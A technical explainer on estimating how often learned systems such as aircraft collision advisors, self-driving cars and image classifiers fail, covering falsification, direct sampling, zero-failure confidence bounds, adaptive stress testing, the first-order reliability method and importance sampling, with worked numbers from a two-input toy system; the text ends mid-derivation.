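# Estimating how often a learned system fails, as opposed to finding inputs on which it fails

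## Failing inputs, failure regions and failure rates

Failure-rate estimation measures how often a system misbehaves in operation. It is part of safety validation, which assesses whether a system is safe enough for its intended use, and it has become more pressing as neural networks have moved into cars, aircraft and other machines that can kill people. A network's behavior comes from training, so engineers cannot determine it from the design, and much of the testing consists of people or algorithms searching for inputs on which the network does something dangerous. These searches find examples of failure, but they don't give a failure rate, because the inputs are chosen for being dangerous rather than typical of use.

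An engineer can work from a single failing example to repair a system, but an authority that has to license it needs to know whether the failure occurs once in a hundred flights or once in a billion. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes estimating this probability as an important step in certification. The estimate is easy to get when failures are common. When they are rare, running the system on sampled inputs and counting failures takes a very large number of runs, and the other methods in the field exist to reduce that number.

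### A network that advises a pilot

Suppose a network watches for other aircraft and advises a pilot to turn left, turn right or hold course. The network is the system under test. The environment is everything around it, including the two aircraft and the way they fly, the pilots, and the sensors that supply positions. The disturbances are the things that vary from one encounter to the next, such as the error in each sensor reading or an unexpected maneuver by the other pilot. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), the conference of the Julia programming language, used a similar example, in which a run of unlucky observation errors misleads a controller until two aircraft collide.

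In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define the general problem for machines that combine software with physical parts. They hold the system and the environment fixed, so that only the disturbances determine what happens, and write s = f(x), where x is the sequence of disturbances in one encounter and s is the resulting sequence of states. A single input x can therefore be long. For a one-minute encounter with one distance error and one bearing error per second, x is a list of 120 numbers.

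In black-box testing, testers feed disturbances into a system and observe the outcome without using any knowledge of its internals. Analysts can sometimes prove a safety property of a small neural network from its weights, but such proofs do not scale to networks with millions or billions of parameters. For these larger networks, as Corso and colleagues argue, running the system and observing what happens is often the only feasible option.

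Testers also need a definition of failure. One that the survey gives for aircraft is the near mid-air collision: at some moment the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at that same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. From this definition follows a margin g(x), a number that scores how safely the system behaves on input x. A positive margin is safe; zero or below is a failure. At each moment t, take the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100, and keep the larger of the two, since one adequate separation is enough. Then keep the smallest value over the whole encounter:

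g(x) = min over t of max( horizontal distance − 500, vertical distance − 100 )

If the aircraft are 520 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically at the worst moment of an encounter, the margin is 20 feet. Corso and colleagues call this kind of score the robustness when it comes from a formally written property, and they count a failure only when the score is strictly below its threshold. Counting ties as failures would give the same failure rate when inputs are continuous, because an exact tie then has essentially no chance of occurring.

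Testers have some freedom in choosing the margin. Horizontal distances run to thousands of feet and vertical ones to hundreds, and Corso and colleagues warn that the variable with the larger values can dominate the score. Dividing each distance by its limit and subtracting 1 removes the imbalance without changing which encounters fail. A search may run faster with one margin than with the other, but the failure rate is the same because it depends only on the sign of g.

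The inputs at which the margin is zero form the behavioral frontier. Near it, a sensor error a few feet larger can turn acceptable behavior into failure. The failure regions are on the far side of the frontier. Each is a connected set of failing inputs, so a tester could move between any two inputs in a region by small steps and the system would fail at every step. One network may have several failure regions. For example, it might give bad advice when the other aircraft overtakes from behind and also, for unrelated reasons, when noise in the bearing flips its advice between left and right every second.

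How often a system fails also depends on the operational distribution p(x), the probability with which each input occurs in real use. Corso and colleagues suggest that engineers build this distribution from expert knowledge or learn it from recorded data, which is a hard problem in its own right. The failure probability P is the total probability that p(x) assigns to all the failure regions. Moving the same network from a quiet rural airfield to a crowded approach path leaves the frontier where it was but changes P, because dangerous encounters become more common.

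### Three tasks and their formulas

Corso and colleagues divide black-box safety validation into three tasks. The formulas here restate theirs in terms of the margin.

Falsification is the search for any input that makes the system fail:

find x such that g(x) ≤ 0

An input on which the system fails is a counterexample. Most falsification algorithms search for one by minimizing the margin over inputs, and stop when it drops below zero. The search does not use the operational distribution, so the counterexample may never occur in practice.

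Most likely failure analysis brings the distribution in. Among all failing inputs it looks for the one with the highest density:

maximize p(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0

Corso and colleagues give a simple score that lets an ordinary minimizer search for the most likely failing input. A safe input's score is its margin, and a failing input's score is −p(x), where p(x) is how likely the input is. The minimizer first moves into a failure region and then through the failing inputs toward the most likely one.

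Failure probability estimation returns a number where the other two return an input:

P = E[ 1{g(x) ≤ 0} ], with x drawn from p(x)

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the operational distribution. So P is the long-run fraction of encounters that end in failure.

Some of these answers are easier to check than others. One run can confirm a counterexample. One run can also confirm that a claimed most likely failure is a failure, but not that it is the most likely, because the search may have missed a likelier one. An estimate of P concerns the entire input space, so no single run can confirm or refute it. A Stanford AI Lab blog post by the survey team also separates searching from estimating when it matches methods to tasks. It describes optimization, path planning and reinforcement learning as suited to the two searches, and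 importance sampling as suited to estimating the probability. Importance sampling draws tests from a distribution chosen to produce more failures, then corrects for that choice. The division is not strict, since Moss and colleagues built a single algorithm that searches for failures, computes the most likely one and estimates the probability, all from a statistical model that it refits as results come in.

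### A system with two inputs

A toy system makes these quantities concrete. Let the input be x = (x₁, x₂), two independent numbers that each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One can think of x₁ as the error in a distance reading and x₂ as the error in a bearing, each in units of its usual spread. The system fails if x₁ ≥ 4, which is region A, or if x₂ ≥ 4.5, which is region B. A suitable margin is

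g(x) = min( 4 − x₁, 4.5 − x₂ )

and the frontier consists of two straight edges that meet at the point (4, 4.5). Tables of the normal distribution give region A a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and region B a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Together they come to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one input in 28,500. Strictly speaking the regions overlap beyond the corner, where both errors are extreme at once, but the overlap has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, and for testing purposes A and B are two separate regions.

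A falsifier could correctly return either (4.3, −0.8) or (1, 7), although a standard normal variable exceeds 7 only about once in 800 billion draws. The most likely failure is (4, 0), the point where the frontier comes closest to the center of the distribution. The most likely failure in region B, (0, 4.5), has about one-eighth the density. The failure probability is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which here comes from a table, so anyone can compare an estimate with the true value. No such table exists for a real network, and the only way to learn the margin at x is to run the system on x.

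### Direct sampling

The simplest way to estimate P is to draw N inputs independently from the operational distribution, run the system on each, and divide the number of failures, k, by N. Statisticians call this naive Monte Carlo, though direct sampling is a more descriptive name.

Its error follows from a short calculation. Each run gives a 1 for a failure, with probability P, or a 0. The square of a 0 or a 1 is the same number again, so the average of the square is also P, and the variance of one run is P − P² = P(1 − P). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. The standard error of the estimate is the square root of that, √(P(1 − P)/N). Dividing by P gives the relative error, the standard error as a fraction of the quantity under measurement:

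relative error = √( (1 − P) / (N P) ) ≈ 1 / √(N P)

The approximation holds because 1 − P is almost exactly 1 when failures are rare. N P is the expected number of failures, so the precision of direct sampling depends only on how many failures it collects. A relative error of ten percent requires about 100 failures, and halving that error requires four times as many.

For the toy system, one failure arrives in about 28,500 draws on average, and 100 failures take about 2.85 million.

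| Draws | Expected failures | Relative error | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 169% | 70% |
| 28,500 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 53% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 35 | 17% | practically none |
| 2,850,000 | 100 | 10% | practically none |

In the second row, a tester who runs just enough tests to expect one failure will see none more than a third of the time. Region B is even harder to observe. About one draw in 294,000 falls in it, so a campaign of 100,000 draws misses it about seven times in ten. A tester who studied the failures from such a campaign would usually conclude that only the distance error matters.

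At one second per run, 2.85 million simulator runs take 33 days on a single machine, and they have to be repeated whenever the developers retrain the network. If a system's failure rate is ten times lower, measuring that rate to the same relative precision takes ten times as many runs.

Direct sampling nonetheless has advantages that more sophisticated methods give up. The formula contains N and P but not the number of input dimensions, so for the same P, an input made up of 120 sensor errors needs no more runs than an input made up of two. The tester doesn't need to know where the failure regions are or how many exist. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over repeated campaigns, and every region contributes to it in proportion to its probability. However, the method wastes information because it records only whether a run failed. A run with a margin of 0.01 and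 a run with a margin of 4 count the same, although the near miss carries much more information about where the frontier lies.

### Many tests and no failure

The failure count is often zero. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, the survey team listed as an open problem how sure one can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure. This question is hard to answer for a search, because the result depends on how well the algorithm looked, but it has an exact answer for direct sampling.

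If the true failure probability is P, one draw passes with probability 1 − P, and N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − P)^N. Suppose a developer wants to claim that P is below some limit p₀. If the claim were false, so that P was p₀ or more, a clean campaign would have a probability of at most (1 − p₀)^N. The developer picks N large enough to push this number down to 5% and, if all the tests then pass, makes the claim at 95% confidence. For p₀ = 10⁻⁴ the condition is

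N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,960

or about 30,000 clean tests. As a rule of thumb the number is 3/p₀. The confidence level describes the procedure: a system that violates the limit would slip through at most one time in twenty. It is not a 95% probability that this particular system is safe.

Corso and colleagues print a different bound for the same situation. They take it from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on how far an average can stray from its true mean, and it has the form

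2 exp(−2 N p₀²)

Setting this equal to 5% with p₀ = 10⁻⁴ gives N = ln(40)/(2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 184 million tests without a failure. That is about 6,000 times as many as the exact calculation requires for the same claim.

The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality assumes so little. It holds for any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so it has to cover the most variable case, a fair coin, whose variance is 1/4. A failure that happens one time in 10,000 has a variance of about 1/10,000, which is 2,500 times smaller, but the inequality doesn't use this. The exponent of the exact expression is about N p₀ and the exponent of Hoeffding's is 2 N p₀², so for p₀ = 10⁻⁴ the ratio between them is 5,000. The remaining factor of about 1.2 comes from the leading 2 in Hoeffding's bound, which guards against estimates that are too high as well as too low, though an estimate based on zero failures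 can only be too low. Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's is very loose for rare events. At p₀ = 0.1 the difference is much smaller, with 29 tests needed under the exact expression and 185 under Hoeffding's.

Even with the exact bound, testing can fail to confirm a true claim. The toy system, with P = 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, satisfies the claim that P is below 10⁻⁴. But a campaign of 30,000 tests would find no failures only about 35% of the time, and the other 65% of the time the developer could not confirm the claim. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 47,400 tests for the same claim, and the toy system would pass it about half the time. The developer has to choose the plan before testing, because extending a campaign after a failure until the numbers look good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

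The bound also requires the tests to be independent and to come from the operational distribution. Thirty thousand inputs that an optimizer picked meet neither condition, so the formula does not apply to them.

### How far a car would have to drive

A well-known application of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles of test driving would establish that an autonomous vehicle is safe. If F is the probability of a failure in any one mile and R = 1 − F is the reliability, the confidence after n miles without a failure is C = 1 − Rⁿ, which is the zero-failure bound in different notation. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle does no worse, testers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death.

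A test needs the fewest miles when no deaths occur, and Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed when they do. Measuring a fatality rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side that a 95% interval spans. This is the rule of about 100 failures again. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that a vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles.

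| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher, with no failure on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, and about five centuries to cover the 11 billion. If the improvement over human drivers were 5% instead of 20%, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and called for simulation, scenario tests and other methods to supplement road testing. They added that uncertainty would remain even then.

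They were right to regard their figures as optimistic. The calculation treats the human rate as a known constant, but the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and could keep falling. Official counts also miss many injuries and crashes.

A researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues objected, in a system-safety mailing list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its miles. Nobody would build such a vehicle without extensive precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. The criticism is fair, and it lowers the mileage needed by a developer with strong prior evidence. But the same researcher found that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence, which someone still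 has to justify.

Events since 2016 have largely confirmed the pattern in the table. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, too few to compare injury rates. Waymo, which grew out of that project, counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and the injury comparison is now possible. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an October 2026 paper on automated driving systems, cites an early analysis of 7.1 million Waymo miles, in which crashes with any reported injury were 80% less frequent than the human benchmark, and a later analysis of 56.7 million miles that could break the result down into eleven types of crash. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, found an injury crash rate 81% lower than human drivers' over about 50 million miles, according to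 ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Detecting differences this large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in the table, because the mileage needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

The same study shows how much the failure rate depends on the definition of failure. Companies must report collisions that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles would have appeared in police records. Comparing all 736 with police-reported crashes involving human drivers would have inflated the automated vehicles' failure rate more than fourfold.

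For deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly reach the 275 million in the table, but that figure applies only if nobody dies over the distance and the vehicle never changes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to separate out fatal crashes in its statistics, and groups them with serious ones. At the national human rate, which is only a rough benchmark for cars that stay on city streets, 271 million miles would bring about three deaths. A fleet with that same rate would record one death or none over that distance about one time in five. Waymo added some 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would need more than forty more years to reach the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock required for a measurement to within 20%, and the software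 will probably have changed by then.

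## What found failures reveal about the failure rate, and what they do not

A search can return dozens of failures in the time that direct sampling takes to return none. The fraction of the search's runs that fail depends more on the search than on the system, so it is not a reliable estimate of the system's failure rate.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) show the size of the effect in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*. They simulated a car turning left at a T-intersection among four other cars, whose drivers occasionally braked, accelerated or signaled unexpectedly. They kept the car's driving policy the same and changed only the method of choosing the other drivers' behavior.

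| How the testers chose the other drivers' behavior | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-likelihood of that behavior in failing runs (nearer zero is likelier) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| Cross-entropy method, which adapts the sampling toward failures | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Every disturbance equally likely | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Sampling steered by a learned estimate of collision probability | 22.2% | −0.95 |

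Only the 0.11% is an estimate of how often the car would crash, and it depends on the disturbance probabilities that the experimenters assumed. The steered sampler produced 200 times as many collisions, so it is good for collecting examples. Making every disturbance equally likely also raised the count, but mostly through sequences of rare events.

Aircraft testing shows a larger gap. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched for near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters between two aircraft carrying a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It searched from 100 starting positions and found a near collision from 18. When other analysts simulated about 6 million encounters with a slightly later prototype, without steering them toward collisions, the probability of a near collision was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴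 per encounter, about a thousandth of 18%. Each search ran 2,000 simulations, so the 18% is the share of starting positions from which that many were enough to find a near collision. More computing time raised that share, but it would not change the system's failure rate.

### What a search does establish

One failing run proves that the system can fail, but not that the failure probability P is above zero, because a single point has probability zero when inputs are continuous. If the margin is negative at the failing input and changes continuously around it, a small neighborhood of that input fails too. P is then positive as long as the operational distribution p(x) gives that neighborhood positive probability. The toy system's counterexample (1, 7) meets these conditions, but inputs near it almost never occur in operation.

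A failing run also gives engineers something to fix. In encounters among three aircraft, Lee and colleagues found cases in which each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two. The system then gave all three the same climb rate, and they closed on one another without gaining vertical separation. The problem arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The developers already knew of it and were working on it.

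An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. For the 82 starting positions where the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was reachable or the algorithm had missed one.

Running the same search on two systems gives some indication of which is safer. Lee and colleagues found 28 encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor TCAS did not, and 39 in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. Direct simulation also indicates that ACAS X is safer. But the ratio of the two counts has no fixed relation to the ratio of the two failure rates, because the search may work better on one system than on the other.

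### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, the method in Lee and colleagues' experiments, looks for the most likely failure. It treats the tester as a player in a game against the system: at each time step the player picks a disturbance, the simulator advances, and the player collects a reward. Reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and reward, then finds sequences with a high total. The reward has three cases:

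- if the run ends in a failure, a fixed bonus;
- if it ends safely, minus the miss distance, which is how far the run stayed from a failure;
- at every earlier step, the logarithm of the probability density of the chosen disturbance.

Because each step's reward is a log density, the rewards sum to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. If the bonus is large enough, the player learns first to cause a failure and then to cause it through the most likely sequence it can find. Suppose a driver does nothing unusual with probability 0.976 per step, brakes moderately with probability 0.01 and brakes hard with probability 0.001. A ten-step collision that needs one hard braking scores 9 ln 0.976 + ln 0.001 ≈ −7.1. One that needs two moderate brakings scores 8 ln 0.976 + 2 ln 0.01 ≈ −9.4. The player earns more reward for the first, which is about ten times as likely.

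Lee and colleagues received the prototype as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so their search could not save a promising state and return to it. They had the player choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same run, so replaying a list of seeds returns the simulation to any earlier point.

The likelihoods of found failures are easy to mistake for frequencies. One near collision had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but that doesn't mean it happens once in 10¹⁷ encounters, because a density over dozens of continuous quantities depends on their units. Recording the pilots' vertical speeds in meters instead of feet would multiply the density by 3.28 for every vertical speed in the sequence, without changing how often the encounters happen.

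Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that knowing the most likely failure "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures", since no other failure is more likely. This bounds the probability of each failure, but not their total probability. If no failing sequence has a probability above 10⁻⁹ but a million sequences fail, the total failure probability P could be as high as 10⁻³.

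Even the bound on single failures holds only if the search has found the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues warn that the method can settle on a local maximum instead. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those from the tree search used in earlier work, which is evidence that this happens.

### Pairs of inputs on either side of the frontier

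Another kind of search looks for the behavioral frontier instead of a single failure. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that returns pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other.

It starts from inputs that the system handles well, copies each one, and alters one copy slightly. The alterations act on a model of the input, such as the control points of a road or the curves of a handwritten digit, so the results stay fairly realistic. An evolutionary algorithm then keeps changing the pairs to minimize the product of the two margins, which is negative when the members of a pair fall on opposite sides of the frontier. It also tries to bring the two members close together while keeping each pair far from those already found. An archive stores the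 pairs, and a new pair that is too similar to a stored one replaces it only if the new pair's members are closer together.

Riccio and Tonella compared two digit classifiers that differed only in one training setting. One misclassified 0.89% of test images and the other 15.66%, about 18 times as many. The average distance from a clean reference digit to the frontier was 10.58 for the better classifier and 10.28 for the worse, a difference of 3%. The difference was statistically significant and the distance ranked the classifiers correctly, but nobody could have inferred an 18-fold gap in error rates from it.

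Checking the plausibility of frontier inputs gave a clearer result for a simulated self-driving car. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if its sharpest curve met the American design guideline, a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. With a well-trained network, only 1 of 142 frontier roads was valid, and it exceeded the minimum radius by less than half a foot. With a poorly trained one, 56 of 229 were valid. This is evidence that the better car fails mainly on roads with curves too sharp to meet the guideline. Neither fraction is a failure rate, however, because DeepJanus spreads its pairs along the frontier regardless of how often anyone drives on such roads.

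### The same distance, very different probabilities

Even if a search found the failure nearest to normal operation, its distance would not determine the failure rate. With standard normal inputs, the most typical input is the origin, and three failure regions can all begin at distance 4 from it yet have different probabilities: a disc of radius 0.1 that touches the circle of radius 4 from outside, the half-plane x₁ ≥ 4, and everything outside the circle.

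| Failure region starting at distance 4 | Probability with 2 inputs | Probability with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small disc or ball of radius 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁸³ |
| Half-plane or half-space | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Everything farther away than 4 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1, to about 22 decimal places |

In two dimensions the probabilities differ by a factor of 300, and shrinking the disc would increase that factor without limit. In 100 dimensions the comparison no longer holds at all. The squared distance from the origin is then a sum of 100 squared normal variables, each averaging 1, so a typical input lies about 10 units from the origin and hardly any lie within 4. The half-space keeps its probability because only one coordinate determines whether an input is in it.

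The distance to the nearest failure gives an upper limit on the failure rate, since the rate can't exceed the probability of drawing an input at least that far away. For two input variables the limit is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which may be useful. For 100 it is practically 1. To estimate the failure rate from the distance, an engineer has to assume a shape for the failure region.

### The first-order reliability method

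Structural engineers have long made such an assumption, and they chose the half-space. Their first-order reliability method begins by transforming the inputs into independent standard normal variables. It then finds the point on the frontier closest to the origin, the design point. This is the most likely failure in the transformed space, though not always in the original units, because the transformation stretches some parts of the space more than others. The method replaces the true frontier with the flat surface that touches it at the design point. Rotating the axes so that one of them runs through that point leaves a single coordinate to consider, and the estimate is

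P ≈ Φ(−β)

where β is the distance to the design point and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. According to *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012), Hasofer and Lind proposed β as a reliability index in 1974. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes the method and its second-order extension as perhaps still the most important results behind modern design codes.

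The advantage of this method is its speed. In an example from *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), a program written by ChatGPT reached β = 2.74, and so P ≈ 3.07 × 10⁻³, after six iterations. Direct sampling would need over 30,000 runs to estimate a probability of that size to within 10%. The difference grows as failures become rarer, because the optimizer's work depends on the shape of the frontier and not directly on P.

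For the toy system β is 4, and the method returns 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. This is the exact probability of region A, but it is about 10% below the true total because the calculation leaves out region B. An engineer who knows about both regions can add their probabilities. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) does this for a curved frontier with two design points, at distances of about 2.91 and 3.09. The nearer point alone would give 1.83 × 10⁻³. Both together give 2.82 × 10⁻³, compared with 3.02 × 10⁻³ from 100 million random samples.

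The curvature of the failure boundary is a separate source of error. The method returns 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for each of the three regions that start at distance 4. With two inputs, this estimate is 28 times too high for the small disc and about 10 times too low for the outside of the circle. With 100 inputs, it is about 30,000 times too low for the outside of the sphere. *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) describes a second-order method that partly corrects this by fitting a curved surface at the design point. Neither method works if the optimizer stops at the wrong point. The search assumes that the margin falls steadily on the way to the nearest failure, which is not guaranteed for a large neural network.

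### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

Research on image classifiers has tested the half-space assumption on neural networks. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier misjudge it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether such examples lie surprisingly close to ordinary images, given how often the same classifiers fail on images with random noise. If noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value causes an error with probability μ, and the errors fill a half-space, the nearest error lies at distance

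d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

This is the first-order formula solved for the distance. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. An image in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 from the original. A 1% error rate among such copies implies a failure more than 20 times closer to the original.

Ford and colleagues then measured real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used an optimizer to look for the closest error. For most images, the error it found was about as far away as the half-space formula predicts from the error rate in noise. But the formula can be far off for a single image. For one picture of a panda, it predicted an error at distance 0.246, while one attack found an error at 0.189 and another found one at 0.024.

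They also used a theorem that makes no assumption about shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It concerns the distance from a typical noisy image to the nearest error, whereas the formula above measures from the clean image. If ε is the median of that distance over random noisy images, the inequality can be rearranged to

μ ≤ Φ(−ε/σ)

Among all failure regions with the same median distance, the half-space has the highest failure probability. Knowing the median distance ε exactly would therefore give an upper bound on the failure probability, which the nearest failure alone could not. But a search may miss the closest error and report one farther away. Overestimating ε makes the bound too low, so the system looks safer than it has been shown to be.

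The noise rate also differs from the error rate on ordinary images. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task for which they knew the correct answer for every input. With nearly unlimited training data, the network's ordinary test errors lay close to the true boundary between classes, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. When they restricted the attacks to images the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Most of the nearby failures therefore lay outside the operational distribution and contributed nothing to P.

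### Finding faults or measuring reliability

Software engineers argued over a similar choice long before anyone tested neural networks. Debug testing uses inputs that seem likely to expose faults, while operational testing draws inputs as users would supply them, which is direct sampling. The dispute is about which method makes the program more reliable for users.

A common form of debug testing divides the inputs into classes and tests each class. Suppose a program fails on 1% of its inputs and the tester can make 100 runs. Random operational inputs reveal at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. One run in each of 100 equally likely classes does no better if failures are spread evenly among the classes, but is certain to find a failure if they fill a single class. If all the failures are in one class that covers half of operation and still gets only one run, the chance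 drops to 2%. Dividing the inputs helps when the tester has a good idea of where the faults are, but can otherwise lower the chance of finding a failure.

Repairing some faults also lowers the failure rate more than repairing others. In the toy system, repairing region B lowers P from 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, while repairing region A lowers it to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Operational testing finds failures in proportion to their probability, so the first failure it finds is in A nine times out of ten. A search that starts from a random operational input and follows the margin downhill ends in B 36% of the time, because x₂ starts closer to its limit than x₁ in 36% of cases.

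Operational testing can take many runs to produce a first failure, while a downhill search of the toy system may find one in a few dozen. Search is therefore a better use of a simulator early in development, when failures are plentiful and all need fixing, but a release decision still requires an estimate of the failure rate. The automotive safety standard ISO/PAS 21448 requires both kinds of evidence. As Riccio and Tonella summarize it, developers must identify unsafe situations and then demonstrate that these are sufficiently implausible.

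### When the nearest failure matters more

The case for falsification is strongest when someone is trying to make the system fail. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring a network by the probability of a violation, which they estimate with a method for rare events. They criticize using the smallest successful perturbation because it gives little information about how common failures are. But they concede that against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. In the table above, an attacker who can move an input 4 units from the origin can reach all three regions, including the tiny disc, but one limited to 3.9 units can reach none.

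Webb and colleagues tested 500 safety properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, feasible because the network is so small, had shown that 172 of the properties can be violated. For 8 of those 172, ten billion independent random inputs produced no violation. By the zero-failure bound, the probability of violating each of these 8 properties is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, at 95% confidence. A manufacturer worried about chance events could reasonably ignore a risk that small, but an attacker who can set the network's inputs needs only one input that violates a property.

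## Importance sampling around the frontier

Importance sampling uses failures found by a search to estimate the failure rate in far fewer runs than direct sampling needs. The tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution q(x) that produces many failures, then divides the weight of each failure by how many times more likely that input is under q than in real use.

The scaling factor is the importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If an input is a thousand times as likely under q as in operation, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. From N independent draws x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾, the estimate is

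P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{g(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 0} · w(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

Direct sampling is the special case q = p, in which every weight is 1.

To see that the estimate is unbiased, take the average contribution of a single draw from q:

E_q[ 1{g(x) ≤ 0} w(x) ] = ∫ 1{g(x) ≤ 0} · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx = ∫ 1{g(x) ≤ 0} p(x) dx = P

The proposal cancels only where q(x) is above zero, so the proof requires q to be positive wherever a failure has positive probability in operation. If q is zero on some failures, the estimate is too low on average by exactly their probability. In the toy system, if the proposal only produced inputs with x₁ ≥ 4, the estimate would include region A but leave out nearly all of region B. q may be zero on safe inputs, since they contribute nothing to the sum. A normal proposal always meets the condition because its density is positive everywhere, though a finite campaign can still miss a region that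 q rarely samples.

### The variance and the ideal proposal

The variance of a single draw's contribution is E_q[1{g ≤ 0} w²] − P². One factor of w cancels against q as before, which turns the average over the proposal into an average over the operational distribution:

variance of P̂ = ( E_p[ 1{g(x) ≤ 0} w(x) ] − P² ) / N

With all weights equal to 1, the average is P and the formula reduces to the one for direct sampling. A proposal saves runs when the failures that are likely in operation have small weights. If no failure has a weight above 1/3,000, the tester needs at most about 1/3,000 as many runs as with direct sampling.

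The variance is zero when every draw contributes the same amount. For that, q must produce nothing but failures and must produce them in the same proportions as operation does:

q*(x) = 1{g(x) ≤ 0} p(x) / P

The ideal proposal, q*, is the operational distribution p restricted to the failure regions. Every draw from it fails and has the weight p(x)/q*(x) = P, the failure probability, so a single run would return the exact answer. But testers can't compute that weight without already knowing P, or draw from q* without knowing which inputs fail. In practice they choose a distribution whose density they can calculate and try to make it resemble q*.

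For region A, q* is the standard normal distribution restricted to x₁ ≥ 4. Under q*, x₁ has a mean of 4.23 and x₂ is still standard normal. Failures in operation would cluster just past the frontier near the most likely failure, (4, 0), so that point is a natural center for a proposal.

### Region A with a shifted proposal

Suppose the tester moves the operational distribution so that its center lies at (4, 0) and leaves its shape alone. The terms in x₂ cancel, and the weight is

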